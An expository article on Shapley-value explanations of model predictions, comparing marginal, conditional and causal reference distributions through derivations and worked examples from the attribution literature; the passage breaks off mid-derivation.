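# Marginal, conditional and causal reference distributions in Shapley-value explanations

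## How a Shapley explanation is built, and where the reference distribution enters

Shapley values divide the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Lloyd Shapley published them in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory. Since about 2010, machine learning researchers have used them to divide a model's prediction among its features (the input variables). Each feature gets a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Computing these numbers requires deciding what the model would output if only some of the features were known. There are several defensible ways to decide this, and they give different explanations of the same prediction when features are correlated.

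### Splitting a loan score

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, trained a model on data from the lending platform Lending Club to predict from five features whether a borrower would default. The model gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, which was 0.14 above the average of 0.14 over all applicants. The lender would have rejected this applicant at a cutoff that approves 15% of applications. An explanation has to divide the 0.14 difference among the five features. One split they computed gave 0.10 to the number of recently opened accounts, 0.03 to the address, and 0.00 each to credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio. These values sum to 0.13 rather than 0.14 because of rounding.

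Such a split would be easy if the model added up a separate term for each feature, but in most models in use, the effect of one feature depends on which others are already in place. The same problem arises in game theory. Suppose an owner and a worker earn 100 together and nothing apart. Whoever arrives second seems to have brought in the whole 100. Shapley's solution was to average what each player adds on arrival over every possible order of arrival, which here gives 50 to each.

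For a model, the features are the players. Write $M$ for their number and $v(S)$ for the value function, which assigns a number to every set $S$ of features: the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is then

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(\mathrm{pre}_j(\pi)\cup\{j\}) - v(\mathrm{pre}_j(\pi))\Big]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $M!$ orders and $\mathrm{pre}_j(\pi)$ stands for the features that come before $j$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same features ahead of $j$, so it saves work to collect them:

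$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\subseteq \{1,\dots,M\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\Big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\Big]$$

The fraction is just the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $j$. With three features there are six orders. Feature 1 comes first in two of them, last in two, and in the middle in two, once behind feature 2 and once behind feature 3. So, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, write it out,

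$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\big[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(\{1,3\})-v(\{3\})\big] + \tfrac13\big[v(\{1,2,3\})-v(\{2,3\})\big]$$

The usual argument for this formula over any other is that it alone satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the Shapley values add up to $v(\text{all features}) - v(\emptyset)$, so no part of the gap goes unexplained.
- Symmetry: if adding $i$ and adding $j$ have the same effect on $v$ for every set that contains neither, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
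- Dummy: if adding $j$ never changes $v$, whatever the set, then $\phi_j = 0$.
- Linearity: the Shapley values of a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their Shapley values. If the value functions of two models average in this way, so do their explanations.

Efficiency is the easiest of these properties to satisfy. Within any single order, each contribution starts where the last one stopped, so the contributions add up to the full gap before any averaging. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use this to point out that one can weight the orders unequally and still keep efficiency, linearity and dummy. Asymmetric Shapley values do this by counting only the orders in which causes join before their effects, but they lose symmetry.

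### What the axioms leave open

The four axioms are all statements about $v$, and none mentions the model $f$. This was harmless in Shapley's setting because the game came with its $v$. For example, one can look up a firm's profit with a given set of employees at work. A model does not come with a $v$. It turns a complete input into an output, so somebody has to construct a value for an incomplete input, corresponding to the firm's profit with only some employees at work. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), makes this point in a section headed "Machine learning models are not coalitional games".

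When every feature is known, $v$ has to equal the prediction $f(x)$, and when none is known, it equals the average prediction. The loan model has five features and therefore 32 possible sets, so the disagreement about reference distributions concerns the other 30. The choice of distribution changes only how the explanation divides the total among the features, not the total itself.

The uniqueness theorem applies to a given $v$, so several methods can each be the only one that satisfies the axioms for its own $v$ and still contradict one another. Merrick and Taly found such contradictions when they compared existing methods on small models where they could compute everything exactly, which ruled out sampling error. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, traced one apparent paradox to the same dependence on $v$. The dummy axiom gives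 zero to a feature that never changes $v$. Whether a feature that never changes $f$ also gets zero depends on how $v$ is defined from $f$, though it is easy to misread the axiom as guaranteeing this. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, which seems right on this evidence.

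Computing $v(S)$ is difficult because most models cannot take an input with arbitrary missing values, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that popularized these explanations under the name SHAP. For example, a credit model that expects five numbers cannot run on only two. One could train a separate model for every subset of features, an older approach called Shapley regression values, but that takes $2^M$ models, and the explanation then describes all of them instead of the one that scored the applicant. The alternative is to keep the original model and fill in the missing values. The features in $S$ keep the applicant's values, and the dropped features, written $\bar S$, get values from somewhere else. Baseline Shapley takes them all from one chosen reference input. More often, one draws them many times from some distribution,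 called the reference distribution, runs the model on each completed input, and averages the outputs.

### Three ways to fill the gaps

Features are correlated when the value of one gives information about the value of another. For example, applicants with high incomes may tend to have better credit scores. (Strictly, correlation is linear association and the general term is dependence, but much of this literature uses "correlation" for both.) Suppose income is the only known feature and the other four need filling in. Should the values drawn for them depend on the income?

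The marginal version takes none. It keeps the applicant's income and copies the other four features, as a block, from somebody picked at random:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] = \int f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,p(x'_{\bar S})\,dx'_{\bar S}$$

Because the four travel together, the correlations among them survive. Only the tie between them and the income breaks.

The conditional version copies the block from somebody with the same income. It uses a conditional expectation, which is an average over only the cases that share some observed value. An example is the average credit score of people who earn 80,000, as opposed to the average for everybody.

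$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big] = \int f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,p(x'_{\bar S}\mid x_S)\,dx'_{\bar S}$$

Aas and colleagues observe that this is also the best guess at the prediction, measured by squared error, for someone who has seen only the known features.

The causal version also lets the dropped features respond to the known ones, but only where a cause in the world runs that way. Here the formula needs a piece of notation from Judea Pearl, the do-operator, which separates setting a variable from seeing it. Take the example that Heskes and colleagues use, of a model that predicts bike rentals from the season and the temperature. Somebody who reads 30 degrees on a thermometer can infer that it is probably summer. Somebody who heats the air to 30 degrees in January has not brought summer on. In symbols, $p(\text{season}\mid \text{temperature}=30)$ piles up on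 the summer months, whereas $p(\text{season}\mid do(\text{temperature}=30))$ is the same as $p(\text{season})$. In the other direction the two agree: if one could make it winter, the temperature would fall to where it usually is in winter. With this notation,

$$v_{\text{caus}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \int f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,p(x'_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S = x_S))\,dx'_{\bar S}$$

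When the season is known, the causal version draws the temperature from the same distribution as the conditional version, but when the temperature is known, it draws the season from the same distribution as the marginal version.

Other causal structures give different results. Heskes and colleagues consider obesity and sleep apnea as features in a model of hours slept. If a shared genetic predisposition produces both and neither affects the other, setting one leaves the other unchanged, and the causal values equal the marginal ones. If each condition worsens the other, setting either one changes the other, and the causal values equal the conditional ones. For this reason, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe the causal values as a generalization of the other two in their paper on *shapr*, a software package that computes all three versions. All these structures can produce exactly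 the same correlations, so a user cannot tell which one holds from data on the features alone. The causal version therefore needs an assumption about the causal structure that the marginal and conditional versions do not.

If the features are independent of one another, the whole question disappears. Knowing some of them then carries no information about the rest, $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$ is the same as $p(x_{\bar S})$, and setting a feature has no effect on the others either (barring the freak case of a causal effect that a hidden common cause cancels exactly). All three versions coincide. For a linear model, $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$, they then have a form one can compute by hand:

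$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

The reason is short. Before feature $j$ joins, its term in the sum stands at its average, $\beta_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$. When it joins, the term becomes $\beta_j x_j$ and no other term moves, so the contribution is the same in every order. If a linear loan model added 0.02 for each recently opened account, an applicant with five more than average would get 0.10 for that feature. The base value to which these contributions add is the average prediction, $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\mathbb{E}[X_j]$. (Lundberg and Lee's own statement of the result gives the intercept alone as the base value, which is right only if the average terms sum to zero.)

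When features are correlated, the marginal version keeps this formula because it draws the unknown features independently of the known values. The formula changes in the conditional version because learning $x_j$ shifts the expected values of the features correlated with it. This changes those features' terms in the sum, and $\phi_j$ includes part of that change. The causal version includes such a change only when feature $j$ causes it.

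### One word with two meanings

The terms in this literature are inconsistent, and "interventional" is the most confusing because one can intervene on two different things. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a real person's features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Changing one of those numbers leaves the others as they were, even if the corresponding facts about the person would have changed together. Applying the do-operator to the numbers therefore gives the marginal distribution, and "interventional Shapley values" became a name for the marginal version. Heskes and colleagues apply the same operator to the features in the world, which gives a different distribution. They called their version "causal" because "interventional" was already in use. However, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional baseline" for the causal version, in which draws follow the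 causal structure of the data.

The data manifold is the region of feature combinations that occur in the data. Conditional Shapley values are also called on-manifold because their draws stay inside this region, and marginal Shapley values are called off-manifold because their draws can leave it.

| Version | Source of the dropped features | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $p(x_{\bar S})$ | interventional (as in Sarpong and Commey); off-manifold; "input distribution" in Merrick and Taly; "random baseline" in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* |
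| Conditional | $p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)$ | observational; conditional expectation Shapley; on-manifold |
| Causal | $p(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))$ | "interventional baseline" in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* |
| Baseline | one chosen reference input | single-reference |

### An explanation needs a "normal"

The choice of reference distribution can also be approached without starting from probability. In *Norm Theory* (1986), the psychologists Kahneman and Miller proposed that people judge an event against a norm they construct on the spot from similar experiences they remember or alternatives they can imagine. They applied this idea to conversations about causes, among other things. A related view in the social sciences is that explanations are contrastive. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*,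 adopt its formulation that an explanation always answers a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?"

A Shapley explanation has this form too, and the reference distribution supplies the Q. Merrick and Taly give the example of software that grades a student's paper B+. The student presumably wants to know what separates the paper from those that got an A−, rather than from all the papers. They likewise compared the rejected loan applicant with accepted applicants only, whose average score was 0.05. The number of recently opened accounts still had the largest attribution, 0.11. Credit score and income, which had attributions of zero in the comparison with all applicants, now got 0.02 each, and the debt-to-income ratio got 0.03.

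That comparison changes the pool of people from whom values for the dropped features are drawn, which changes the gap from 0.14 to 0.23. The marginal, conditional and causal versions all start from the same pool but differ in which people in it are a fair comparison once some features are known. Heskes and colleagues apply the idea of a norm to this choice. A temperature of 13 degrees is warm for a winter day but cool for a fall day, and a person explaining the bike rentals on two such days would likely mention this. Marginal Shapley values compare both days with the whole year's temperatures and so explain them in the same way, which Heskes and colleagues call a "very simplistic, counterintuitive interpretation of what's normal".

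I would not lean on the psychology too hard here, though it does make plain what the parties are disagreeing about.

Merrick and Taly draw on Kahneman and Miller's norm theory for a framework that excludes the conditional distribution, and Heskes and colleagues for the causal distribution. If people build their norms to suit the occasion, as the theory holds, no single distribution can be the normal one for every question.

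### How the dispute began

The argument goes back to a shortcut. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional expectation. Since that is hard to compute, they then replaced it with something simpler, in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big] \;\approx\; f\big(x_S,\mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\big)$$

The first step is exact if the features are independent, and the second if the model is also linear. Lundberg and Lee offered both as optional assumptions that simplify the computation. But the middle expression is the marginal value function, which is what Kernel SHAP, their method for explaining any kind of model, computes in practice. It draws the dropped features from the training data without regard to the known ones. Readers could therefore take the conditional version from the paper's definition or the marginal version from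 its algorithm.

In 2019 two groups reached opposite conclusions about the discrepancy between SHAP's definition, which uses a conditional expectation, and its computation, which assumes that features are independent. Aas and colleagues kept the definition and set out to estimate the conditional distribution properly. They warned that assuming independence when features are dependent might make the explanations very wrong, even for a linear model. Janzing and colleagues argued that the independence shortcut was right and the definition was mistaken. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better approximations of the conditional expectation, and gave the work of Aas and colleagues as an example.

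*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows the 2017 definition and calls the conditional version standard, but Jullum and colleagues find that almost all available software still computes only the marginal one.

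## One prediction explained with each distribution

Two features are enough to make the three versions disagree. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The model is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=10\,x_2$$

so it ignores $x_1$ completely. The input is $(1,1)$, one standard deviation above average on both features. The prediction is 10 and the average prediction is 0, so an explanation has to divide 10 between the two features. Heskes and colleagues compared the versions on a model of this form, with letters where this example has numbers.

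### Only one value is in dispute

Two features give four sets of known features, and all three distributions give the same $v$ for three of them. The values with nothing known and with both features known never depend on the distribution, and here they are 0 and 10. With only $x_2$ known, $v$ is also 10, because the model uses only $x_2$ and the value drawn for $x_1$ makes no difference.

The remaining value is $v(\{1\})$, where $x_1=1$ is known and $x_2$ is drawn from the reference distribution. Because the model is linear, $v(\{1\})$ is ten times the average of the values drawn for $x_2$.

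The marginal version draws $x_2$ from the whole population, where its average is 0. The conditional version draws it from cases in which $x_1=1$. For Gaussian features there is an exact formula for the average of one feature given another, which Aas and colleagues use in one of their methods for estimating conditional Shapley values. With means of 0 and variances of 1 it reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1=x_1]=\rho\,x_1$$

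where $\rho$ is the correlation. Cases with $x_1=1$ therefore have an average $x_2$ of 0.8, which gives $v(\{1\})=8$. The average falls short of 1 because the correlation is imperfect: people who are unusual on one feature tend to be somewhat less unusual on the other.

With the causal distribution, $v(\{1\})$ depends on what would happen to $x_2$ if somebody set $x_1$ to 1. It is 8 if $x_2$ would change in line with the correlation, and 0 if $x_2$ would stay as it was.

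| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 8 | 8 or 0 |
| $x_2$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each attribution is a feature's average contribution over the two orders in which the features can join. In the conditional column, if $x_1$ joins first, it moves the expected output from 0 to 8, and $x_2$ adds the remaining 2. If $x_2$ joins first, it adds all 10 and $x_1$ adds nothing. The averages are 4 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. (If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, asymmetric Shapley values would keep only the first order and give 8 and 2.) In the marginal column, $x_1$ adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 10.

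Heskes and colleagues also separate each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect of $x_1$ is zero under every version, since changing $x_1$ alone never changes the output. The 4 points that the conditional version assigns to $x_1$ are all indirect, because they come from the change in the expected value of $x_2$. Researchers disagree about whether these points should be credited to $x_1$.

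### Four causal structures, one dataset

Heskes and colleagues worked through four causal structures that could lie behind the same correlation. With the numbers of this example, the attributions to $(x_1,x_2)$ are:

| Structure | Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (0, 10) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |
| Fork | $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (0, 10) | (4, 6) | (0, 10) |
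| Confounder | a hidden common cause | (0, 10) | (4, 6) | (0, 10) |
| Cycle | each influences the other | (0, 10) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |

The marginal and conditional columns are constant because neither calculation uses the causal structure. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that the conditional value function cannot distinguish "is informative about" from "causes", since one can condition in either direction.

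The conditional answer differs from the causal one in the fork and the confounder. As *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) explains, conditioning also carries information backwards from effects to causes and along back-door paths, which connect two features through a shared cause. The fork has only the backwards route from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and the confounder has only the back-door path.

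It is easy to build the first three structures so that they produce identical data:

- Chain: draw $x_1$ with variance 1, then let $x_2=0.8\,x_1+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 0.36.
- Fork: do the same with the two features swapped.
- Confounder: draw a hidden $z$ with variance 1, and let each feature be $\sqrt{0.8}\,z$ plus its own noise of variance 0.2.

With Gaussian noise, each recipe yields a Gaussian pair with means 0, variances 1 and correlation 0.8. These numbers completely determine a Gaussian pair's distribution, so more rows of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would not help in choosing between (4, 6) and (0, 10). An experiment that sets $x_1$ and checks whether $x_2$ changes would help, if it were possible.

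The two causal directions fit the data exactly equally well only because everything here is linear and Gaussian. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) states that a linear relationship with independent noise can be rewritten with cause and effect reversed if and only if both the cause and the noise are Gaussian. With other distributions, only one direction fits. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) lists two more ways to identify the direction, which are a nonlinear effect with additive noise and an assumption that the noise variances are equal. The equal-variance assumption fails here in both directions, because the variances are 1 and 0.36. Data on the features can therefore sometimes reveal the direction, but only under strong assumptions about how the data arose.

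Knowing that two features affect each other is not enough to determine the causal attributions. The cycle's row follows Heskes and colleagues, who treat the correlation as the equilibrium of a process in which the two features keep adjusting to each other. If somebody holds $x_1$ at 1, $x_2$ settles into the distribution it usually has when $x_1$ is 1, with an average of 0.8. Suppose instead that each feature equals half the other plus independent noise of variance 0.45. The variances are still 1 and the correlation is still 0.8, but setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the average of $x_2$ to only 0.5, because the correlation reflects influence in both directions and the intervention leaves only the effect of $x_1$ on $x_2$. Then $v(\{1\})$ is 5 and the causal attributions are (2.5, 7.5).

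### The conditional formula for two features

Now let the model use both features, $f=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$, and let the correlation be any $\rho$. The means are still 0 and the variances 1. The conditional value function is

$$v(\emptyset)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=b_1x_1+\rho\,b_2x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=b_2x_2+\rho\,b_1x_2,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=b_1x_1+b_2x_2$$

Averaging what feature 1 adds in the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big(b_1x_1+\rho\,b_2x_1\big)+\tfrac12\big(b_1x_1-\rho\,b_1x_2\big)=b_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\big(b_2x_1-b_1x_2\big)$$

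and $\phi_2$ is the same with the subscripts swapped. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, derive an equivalent formula for a gene and a disease state. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives it too, and finds the first term intuitive but the second difficult to interpret.

The second term comes from averaging over the two orders in which the features can join. Given $x_1$, the expected value of feature 2's term in the model is $\rho\,b_2x_1$. Feature 1 gets this amount when it joins first, which is half the time. When feature 2 joins first, it gets $\rho\,b_1x_2$ from feature 1's term. Each feature thus gains half of what it predicts about the other's term and loses half of what the other predicts about its own. In the opening example $b_1=0$, so feature 1 loses nothing and gains $\tfrac{0.8}{2}\times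 10=4$.

At $\rho=0$ the second term vanishes and the marginal answer remains. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the two features become copies of each other, so practically every input has $x_1=x_2=x$, and the formula tends to

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\frac{(b_1+b_2)\,x}{2}$$

As the two features become identical, conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between them, whatever their coefficients. At the input $(1,1)$, the conditional explanation in this limit is (5, 5) for each of the models $10x_2$, $10x_1$ and $5x_1+5x_2$, while the marginal explanations are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (5, 5), respectively. The three models make practically the same predictions on inputs that occur in the data.

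"Splitting the credit" is a poor description when the two features point in opposite directions. Take the original model with $\rho=0.8$ and the input $(1,-1)$, an unusual pair at that correlation. The prediction is $-10$, and the conditional attributions are 4 and $-14$. When $x_1$ comes first, it raises the expected output to 8, and $x_2$ then lowers it by 18. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_2$ an attribution larger in magnitude than the whole gap between the prediction and the average output.

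The general model also shows that the match between the conditional and causal columns in the chain row was a coincidence of $b_1=0$. In a chain, setting $x_2$ does nothing to $x_1$, so feature 1 still gains from feature 2's term but no longer loses from its own. Heskes and colleagues' derivation gives

$$\phi_1=b_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,b_2x_1,\qquad \phi_2=b_2x_2-\frac{\rho}{2}\,b_2x_1$$

For $f=5x_1+10x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with $\rho=0.8$, the marginal attributions are (5, 10) and the conditional attributions are (7, 8). The causal attributions are (9, 6) if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and (3, 12) if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. All four pairs explain the same prediction of 15, but $x_2$ has the larger attribution in every pair except (9, 6).

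The choice of distribution also shifts credit between features in nonlinear models. Van de Wiel and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on a gene and on the square of a disease state, where the gene partly determines the disease state. Instead of a single prediction, they divided up the share of the outcome's variance that the fitted model explained, which was 0.88. The marginal version gave 0.11 to the gene and 0.66 to the disease state, while the conditional version gave them 0.25 and 0.50.

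### Adding a third feature

With more features the calculation is the same, but it needs matrices. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, write out the conditional Shapley values of any linear model with Gaussian features. For a model with a single output and a column of coefficients $b$,

$$\phi_i=b^{\top}M_i\,(x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ holds the feature means. The matrix $M_i$ records how much the expected values of all the features shift when feature $i$ becomes known, averaged over the sets it can join with the usual Shapley weights. It depends only on the variances and correlations of the features, so one can compute it once and reuse it for every input.

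*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-feature example with the model $f=x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ and the input $(1,1,1)$. The features again have mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal attributions are $(1, 2, 3)$ whatever the correlations, but the conditional attributions depend on which features are correlated.

Suppose only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated. Then $x_1$ carries no information about the other two and keeps its 1. The two-feature formula applies to the pair:

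$$\phi_2=2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

At $\rho=0.8$ these are 2.4 and 2.6, and both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1. Their sum stays at 5. Chen and colleagues describe this as correlation splitting the coefficients "as credit between correlated variables".

When every pair of features has the same correlation, the three-feature formulas of van de Wiel and colleagues give the last row below.

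| Correlations | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 between $x_2$ and $x_3$ only | 1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 between every pair | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

In the last row, $x_1$ gets about 86% as much credit as $x_3$, though its coefficient is a third as large. The attribution to $x_2$ is back at 2 because the credit it gains from $x_3$ equals the credit it loses to $x_1$.

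## The case for the marginal distribution

In the example $f=10\,x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional version gives $x_1$ 4 of the 10 points. Yet changing $x_1$ alone would leave the output at 10, because the program does not use $x_1$. Supporters of the marginal version want an explanation to describe what the program did with its inputs.

Janzing and colleagues turned this intuition into an argument about causes. Much recent work on Shapley explanations has adopted the marginal version because of this argument, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

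### Inputs and the facts they record

The argument depends on distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers fed into the program. Janzing and colleagues write $\tilde X_j$ for the true feature, such as an applicant's income, and $X_j$ for the input, which normally has the same value because somebody copied it from the true feature.

In the causal structure, the true features can influence one another in any way or share hidden causes. Each true feature determines its own input, and the inputs together determine the output $Y$. No input influences another. For example, typing in a higher income does not change the number in the debt field. $Y$ is the program's output, not the real-world outcome it tries to predict. A disease causes its symptoms, but a diagnostic program computes its output from the symptoms, so in the program the symptoms cause $Y$.

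Now suppose somebody sets the inputs in $S$ to the values $x_S$. In Pearl's framework, an intervention on a variable cuts it off from whatever normally determines it and leaves everything else in place. Here it cuts the copying step for the inputs in $S$. The other inputs still copy their true features, which nobody has touched, so they keep their usual joint distribution:

$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S)) = p(x_{\bar S})$$

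Averaging the model's output over this distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]=v_{\text{marg}}(S)$$

In these formulas the do-operator acts on the inputs, not on the features in the world.

By contrast, the difference between $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1=x_1]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ combines the influence of $X_1$ with that of every input correlated with it. Janzing and colleagues object to attributing the whole difference to $X_1$.

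The argument is attractive partly because the only causal knowledge it needs is that a program's inputs cause its output, which is true of every program. It doesn't require knowing whether the inputs affect each other, such as whether income affects debt.

The conclusion follows from the separation of inputs from features, so a critic has to reject that separation, as Heskes and colleagues do, or ask for something other than an account of the program. The argument shows that the values drawn for the dropped features should not depend on the known ones, but not that they should come from the whole population. When someone sets inputs by hand, no distribution for the remaining inputs is more natural than the others. Janzing and colleagues use the population because they want to explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, an explanation they consider especially useful for understanding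 outliers.

### An audit of a moving company

Janzing and colleagues say that all their ideas were already present, at least implicitly, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016). Datta, Sen and Zick wanted a way to audit automated decisions when the inputs are correlated. Their example is a program that helps a moving company choose whom to hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both inputs, correlated with each other and with the decisions. Which of them the program uses matters legally, since a company may be able to defend selecting on lifting ability as a business necessity.

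The auditor in the example sees that the program approves 20% of women. Replacing every woman's gender with a random value leaves the number approved unchanged, but doing the same with lifting ability changes it substantially. The auditor concludes that lifting ability influences the program's decisions about women more than gender does. Random replacement works here because it breaks the correlation between the replaced input and the other inputs.

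Changing one input at a time can miss an input's influence. If a program approves only people who are both old and rich, changing either input alone makes no difference for somebody young and poor. Datta and colleagues therefore replaced whole sets of inputs and used the Shapley formula to average what each input adds. This in effect produced marginal Shapley values a year before the SHAP paper. Their method starts with the complete input and randomizes more and more of it, while the marginal value function starts with nothing known and adds features. Both give the same attributions, because removing features in one order passes through the same partial sets as adding them in the reverse order.

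They also compared their measure with ordinary measures of association. They trained classifiers on US census data to predict income and on survey data to predict whether a young person had been arrested, once with gender as an input and once without. The logistic regression results were:

| Data | Gender an input? | Correlation of gender with output | Influence of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | yes | 0.218 | 0.036 |
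| Census | no | 0.215 | 0 |
| Arrests | yes | 0.265 | 0.135 |
| Arrests | no | 0.253 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definition of the measure, so they are not findings. The more informative result is that the correlations hardly change when the program loses access to gender, so an auditor could not use them to tell whether the program had access.

### Two features that always agree

Janzing and colleagues argued against the conditional version with a simple example. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always have the same value. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. For the input $(1,1)$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so the difference to divide between the features is 1/2.

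| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal column, $x_1$ adds 1/2 whether it joins first or second, and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (1/2, 0). In the conditional column, whichever feature joins first adds 1/2, because either value reveals the other, and the second adds nothing. Each feature joins first in one of the two orders, so the attributions are (1/4, 1/4).

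The dummy axiom for $v$ still holds, but Janzing and colleagues argue that what people care about is whether a feature changes $f$. (The marginal calculation has to run the model on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. That is harmless with this $f$ but not with every model.)

Merrick and Taly adapted the moving company example to show why an auditor might object to the conditional version. Of the applicants, 10% are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 50% are men who are good lifters. The program recommends every man and no woman. A man who lifts well gets a score of 1, which is 0.1 above the average. The marginal version attributes all of the 0.1 to gender. The conditional version attributes 0.05 to gender and 0.05 to lifting ability, because every good lifter in the data is a man. A reader of the conditional explanation could easily conclude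 that the program uses lifting ability, when it uses only gender.

Rozenfeld extended the causal argument by examining the causal assumptions implicit in the conditional version. With two features, the conditional attributions are the average of two sets of asymmetric Shapley values, one for each causal direction. In the $10\,x_2$ example, these are (8, 2) if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and (0, 10) if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, which average to the conditional attributions, (4, 6). Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlations as causal effects, and that the direction of these effects depends on which feature is joining the coalition.

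The algebra is correct, but it is an objection to the conditional version only if one reads its attributions as causal. Someone who uses $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ to forecast the prediction from partial information is not claiming that any feature causes another.

### Which dependence the marginal version ignores

Marginal Shapley values ignore correlations between the known features and the dropped ones, but they keep correlations among the dropped features. The common description of them as ignoring correlations between features is therefore too broad.

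Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give an example in which drawing features separately changes the average prediction. Two features are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, and the model is their product, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$. The average prediction is 0.5. Drawing each feature separately from its own distribution would produce (1, 1) only a quarter of the time, so the average would be 0.25.

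| Known features at $(1,1)$ | Marginal $v$ | $v$ with each feature drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| either one | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal attributions are 0.25 each. Separate draws give 0.375 each, for a total of 0.75, although the prediction is only 0.5 above the average. So separate draws change the total as well as how it is divided. The example also shows that correlations can affect marginal attributions when the model is not linear. If the two features were independent, with the same individual frequencies, the marginal attributions would also be 0.375 each.

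Several papers confuse the two procedures. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes "interventional" SHAP as averaging each dropped feature independently over its own distribution, which is the procedure with separate draws. Merrick and Taly, like Sundararajan and Najmi, attribute separate draws to Datta and colleagues, whose definition for sets of inputs in fact uses the joint distribution. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the procedures and uses Merrick and Taly's term "joint-marginal" for the one with separate draws. Analysts in its user study rated joint-marginal explanations the clearest, even though separate draws produce more unrealistic inputs.

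Cutting the dependence between known and dropped features has a further consequence: marginal Shapley values contain only direct effects. Suppose feature $j$ joins the known set $S$, and write $R$ for the features that remain dropped. Its marginal contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,x_j,X_R)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_j,X_R)\big]$$

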